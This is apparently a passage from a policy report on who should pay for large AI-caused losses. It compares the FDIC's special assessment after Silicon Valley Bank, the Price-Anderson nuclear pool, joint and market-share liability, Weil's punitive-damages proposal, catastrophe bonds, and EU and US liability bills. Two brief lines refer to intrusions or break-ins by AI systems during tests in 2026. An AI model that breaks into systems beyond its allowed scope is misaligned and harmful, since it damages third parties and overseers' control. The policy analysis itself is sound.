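Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. It was not a G-SIB, so it had no surcharge. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, which left 88% of the bank's deposits uninsured. *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026) reports that rising interest rates had cost the bank at least $4.52 billion on its bonds. Its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Two days after the bank failed, the government decided that its failure and Signature Bank's threatened the whole system, which allowed the FDIC to protect every depositor in full.

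The law required the FDIC to recover the cost of this decision from the banking industry. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2023), attributes 88% of Silicon Valley Bank's estimated $17.8 billion loss to protecting uninsured depositors, and 67% of Signature's $0.9 billion. Together these come to $16.3 billion. The FDIC divided that sum by the uninsured deposits of the remaining banks, leaving out the first $5 billion at each banking group, and spread the payments over two years:

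quarterly charge = 0.0336% × (uninsured deposits on 31 December 2022 − $5 billion)

A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits therefore paid $33.6 million a quarter. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) explains that the agency cut the rate for the eighth payment to 0.0297% to avoid collecting too much, so this bank paid (7 × 33.6) + 29.7, or $264.9 million, in total. A bank with $5.1 billion of uninsured deposits paid only about $265,000. The charge rises gradually from zero, whereas a company just over the designation threshold takes on all the duties at once.

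The rule covered 114 banking groups out of more than 4,000 insured banks. JPMorgan Chase reported a $2.9 billion charge, and the six largest banks reported a combined $9.4 billion, according to Banking Dive. By the end of 2025, the FDIC had collected $14.7 billion and was still owed $2.0 billion, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* (Gentry, 2025).

These banks did not have to have done anything wrong to be charged. The law required the FDIC to consider who benefited from the rescue, and the agency reasoned that banks with many uninsured deposits would have suffered most if the run had spread. Some commenters wanted a charge based on risk, and one suggested adjusting it for each bank's capital and exposure to interest rates, but the FDIC kept the simpler formula. Another commenter objected that the G-SIBs had not benefited at all. This objection has some merit, since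 their uninsured deposits fell by only 2.1% in the first quarter of 2023, against about 8% for the industry. But six of the eight lost uninsured deposits, one of them nearly 17%, and nobody knows what they would have lost without the rescue.

The formula used balances from before the failure, so no bank could lower its bill by shrinking for a day, as G-SIBs do in December. For the same reason, the charge could not make banks more careful in 2023. If banks expect another such charge, they might rely less on uninsured deposits, but a bank that manages its interest-rate risk well would still pay as much as a reckless one of the same size.

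The FDIC is separately suing 17 of the bank's former executives and directors for alleged gross negligence and breaches of duty. In August 2026 a federal judge found that the finance chief, the treasurer and others had acted negligently. The judge also rejected a $1.71 billion claim against the FDIC from the trust that succeeded the bank's parent company. The FDIC had counted that claim as a loss when it set the charge, so the banks should get back roughly a tenth of what they paid if the ruling survives any appeal and other losses don't rise. The depositors had their money within days, while the question of fault took more than three years to reach this point.

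### Reactor owners who insure one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 decides in advance who pays after an American nuclear accident. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must assume all liability to the public, and after a severe release they must give up most of their legal defences. Victims don't have to find out whether the owner or a parts supplier made the mistake. (With a similar rule for AI tests, someone harmed by the break-in during Meta's test could have claimed from Meta without waiting for it to settle the matter with its vendor.)

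The money comes in two layers. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, which cost an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors.) If damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to these limits:

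| | Per reactor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site of the accident | | $0.5 billion |
| Payments from all 95 reactors | $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
| Possible 5% surcharge | $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Limit on the industry's liability | | About $16.3 billion |

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors owes $474 million even if it runs all of them perfectly. It can pay over two years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. The owner of the failed reactor has also lost a power station, but it contributes the same $47 million per reactor as everyone else.

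Nobody has ever had to pay into the second layer. The largest claims came from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, for which insurers paid about $71 million. A much worse accident could exhaust both layers. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American disaster, with releases from three reactors, would be limited to $47.8 billion. Congress would decide whether victims got anything beyond that, and the Act names no source for the money.

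Sharing losses in this way gives each owner a reason to worry about the others. The industry polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which utilities founded after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other power companies, review every American reactor about every two years, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Chief executives have to attend meetings about the results, and Claims Journal (2010) credits INPO's success to their involvement and the private, highly critical reviews. According to presentation slides published by CSIS, INPO's ratings also affect insurance premiums, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership.

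It is less clear that the shared bill created this system. Devanney argues that it did, because Price-Anderson had made the plants one another's insurers. But the pool dates from 1975, four years before INPO, and at the time an owner could owe no more than $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere. Owners were probably more afraid that another meltdown would turn the public and regulators against every plant. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says only that utilities backed INPO because any one utility's actions affect them all, which fits both explanations. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) modelled the payments and found that larger ones strengthen the incentive to install safety systems. The payments are now more than 30 times as large as in 1979, before adjusting for inflation.

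It is also hard to say how much safer the reviews made reactors. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success, but government rules became stricter over the same period, and INPO's reports are confidential. Utilities in 1979 also had local monopolies, so they could let another company's engineers inspect a plant without risking the loss of customers. An AI developer would be much more reluctant to let a competitor's staff inspect its operations.

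### Three developers and a loss of $10 billion

Where no special law applies, victims have to sue. A developer can be negligent even if it was no more careless than its competitors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugs didn't have one either, but the court found the boat at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer that skips a safety test therefore has a weak defence in court if it argues that its competitors skip the test too.

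Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. Attacks using their models cause a loss of $10 billion, and A is insolvent. If the attackers needed all three models, the loss can't be separated into parts, and a court that found all three liable could apply joint and several liability. Victims can then collect the full amount from any defendant, and the defendants divide the bill among themselves afterwards. If the attackers used only one model and nobody knows which, that rule fits badly because two of the three developers did no harm.

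The California Supreme Court faced the second problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Around 200 companies had sold it, and she could not find out which one had made the pills her mother took. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved it could not have made those pills. California later confirmed that a company does not have to cover the share of one that is missing or insolvent.

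If all three developers can pay, both rules can produce the same final bills of $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion. With A insolvent, and B and C dividing any shortfall in proportion to their market shares, the results are:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 0 | $6 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Market-share liability | 0 | $3 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |

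So either the solvent developers or the victims have to bear A's $5 billion. Joint and several liability protects the victims, and it gives B and C a reason to care whether A is careful and insured. It can be harsh on C, which pays double its share. But if the law requires negligence and C took reasonable care, C isn't liable, and B pays the whole $10 billion. A careful firm is at much greater risk under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it did nothing wrong. Many American states have limited joint and several liability so that a defendant with a small share of the fault pays only that share.

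Market-share liability worked tolerably for the drug DES because every company sold much the same pill, but AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards. Sales also don't reliably show which models attackers use, since an open model can earn no revenue and still be used in thousands of attacks. Investigators often lack the evidence to connect an attack to a model. A court that divided damages by revenue would make the largest commercial developers pay for attacks that mostly used free models.

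The rule also weakens each developer's reason to make its model safer. Suppose each developer's model does cause harm in proportion to its market share, and C halves its model's harm from $2 billion to $1 billion. The total falls to $9 billion, and C pays a fifth of it, or $1.8 billion. C has prevented $1 billion of harm but saved only $200 million, while its competitors save the other $800 million.

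### Charging for the disaster that hasn't happened

Both court rules work only if somebody can pay. If a developer has $50 billion and its model could do $10 trillion of damage, the law can't make it lose more than $50 billion, so the risk of causing the other $9.95 trillion of damage doesn't affect its decisions. The law professor Gabriel Weil tried to solve this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under his proposal, courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents, based on the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct risked.

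Suppose a careless release has a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost of $10 million. It also has a one in 100 chance of a smaller accident that costs its victims $200 million. Then:

punitive damages = expected cost of the disaster / probability of the smaller accident = $10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion

If the smaller accident happens, the developer pays $1.2 billion. Before the release, its expected bill is 1% of that, or $12 million, which equals the full expected cost of both events. A developer that could remove both risks for less than $12 million would save money by doing so.

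This proposal gives the best incentives of any considered here, and careful firms don't pay for careless ones. The intrusions during tests in 2026 were the kind of smaller accident it relies on. But the amount of punitive damages depends on a probability nobody can measure. If the disaster's chance were one in 100,000, they would be $10 billion. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a rule Weil would change. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the victims' compensation will rarely be constitutional. The $1 billion award in the example is five times the compensation, but a $10 billion award would be 50 times.

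Weil's method also has limits. If a model behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, a court never has a chance to charge its developer for the risk beforehand. The formula also assumes that one developer would cause the disaster. If it would take models from three developers, charging each of them for the whole disaster would again collect too much. The court would then have to divide the amount, but even a crude division, such as a third each, would be much closer to the truth than ignoring the disaster. Finally, developers would pay before the catastrophe, and to other people, so the money would not compensate the catastrophe's own victims. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, which would help with losses that insurers are able to cover.

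### A pool for AI developers

Kierans and colleagues see nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI. They suggest having a federal body certify developers' safety practices, and say a limit on liability, like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, could persuade developers to take part. They also want developers to remain responsible when other people misuse their systems, as reactor owners are if poor security lets someone else cause harm.

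The liability limit is the weak part of this idea. Suppose a $100 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. That is worth $500 million a year to society. If the industry's liability stops at $16 billion, the precaution saves the industry only $80 million a year, and if five developers share the liability equally, the developer that pays for the precaution saves only $16 million. None of them would buy it unless certification required it, so the certifier would have to get the standards right with little help from the developers' own interests. According to a Cato Institute article, an economist can defend such a cap only if it offsets another market distortion. Frontier AI has attracted enormous investment without the kind of limit that nuclear power needed to attract investors in the 1950s.

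A pool doesn't need a cap, though, and each member's share would be much larger among a few developers than among 95 reactors. A $15 billion pool with five equal members could cost each of them $3 billion. Each would bear a fifth of any loss that reached the pool, so it would have a far stronger reason than a reactor owner to insist that the others be careful. But if one member became insolvent, the pool would lose a fifth of its money. A shared weakness could also cause trouble at all five at once, just when each was supposed to help the others. Equal payments would ruin a small developer, and payments based on revenue would leave the largest one insuring everyone else.

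The members would also need power over one another, or they would be paying for accidents they couldn't prevent. INPO has that power partly because insurers listen to it. An AI pool could employ its own inspectors, forbid them to share commercial secrets, and charge more to members that fail an inspection. It would need government oversight so that the leading members couldn't use safety standards to keep out new competitors. Even then it would cover only its members, and the developer of a free model in another country would have no reason to join.

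### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting a tool that insurers use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a high yearly payment from a developer. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise, they get it back at the end. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims can still be compensated if the developer becomes insolvent.

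By the article's rough estimate, investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund a year. They would want to be paid that amount plus another four to six times as much for taking on such an uncertain risk, so the fund would cost 10–14% of its value each year. Five developers paying $10 million each a year could therefore support a fund of $350–500 million, which would cover at most 5% of a $10 billion loss. According to the article, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, depending partly on whether regulators made the bonds compulsory.

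A reactor site pays about 0.2% a year for its $500 million of insurance, so the AI cover would cost around 50 times as much. Part of the difference reflects uncertainty about AI risk, since nuclear insurers have decades of claims to learn from. The article suggests that a lack of buyers for the bonds would be a sign that the risk is higher than regulators assume. But investors might also stay away because they did not know how to price the bonds, or because they disliked an investment likely to lose value at the same time as their technology shares.

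To keep developers careful, an independent index would rate their safety, and those with better ratings would pay less. But a developer with $100 million of cover that improved enough to pay 10% of that instead of 14% would save only $4 million a year, which is trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model. Like Mehta's scores, the index would also need testing against real accidents. Before the 2008 crisis, credit-rating agencies gave their highest grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

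Deciding when a fund should pay raises the problem of attribution again. A fund that pays only after a court finds one developer liable pays accurately but slowly. A fund that pays when AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total doesn't have to identify a developer, but the article concedes that this weakens each developer's incentive to be careful, because careful developers' cover also pays for accidents caused by careless ones. Someone would still have to decide which losses were due to AI.

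### Liability laws and bills

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove negligence. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. Courts can also presume that a defect caused the harm if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove.

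That last rule could help with the missing evidence about models, but the directive covers only harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A hospital or bank that lost money in an attack would have to rely on other law. The EU had planned a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI, but abandoned it in early 2025.

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would go further for people who never used the model, by making its developer strictly liable for some harms that would count as negligent or intentional wrongdoing if a person had done the same thing. Neither bill appears to have become law, and the federal one will lapse if it doesn't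 pass before a new Congress begins in January.

These measures give a developer a good reason to fix its own product, and they mostly charge the company whose product did the harm. They don't cover losses larger than the company can pay, so they would work better with compulsory insurance. They also help only victims who can name a defendant. If a thief uses an unknown model to steal someone's savings, the victim can sue only the thief.

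A public fund could compensate those victims, financed by a levy on developers in proportion to their revenue, much as the FDIC charged banks in proportion to their uninsured deposits. If the industry's revenue were $100 billion a year, a 1% levy would cover a $10 billion loss in ten years, and the government could advance the money. Careful developers would pay for harm caused by careless ones and by foreign companies that contribute nothing. The levy would not make models safer, so it could only supplement duties to test and secure them.
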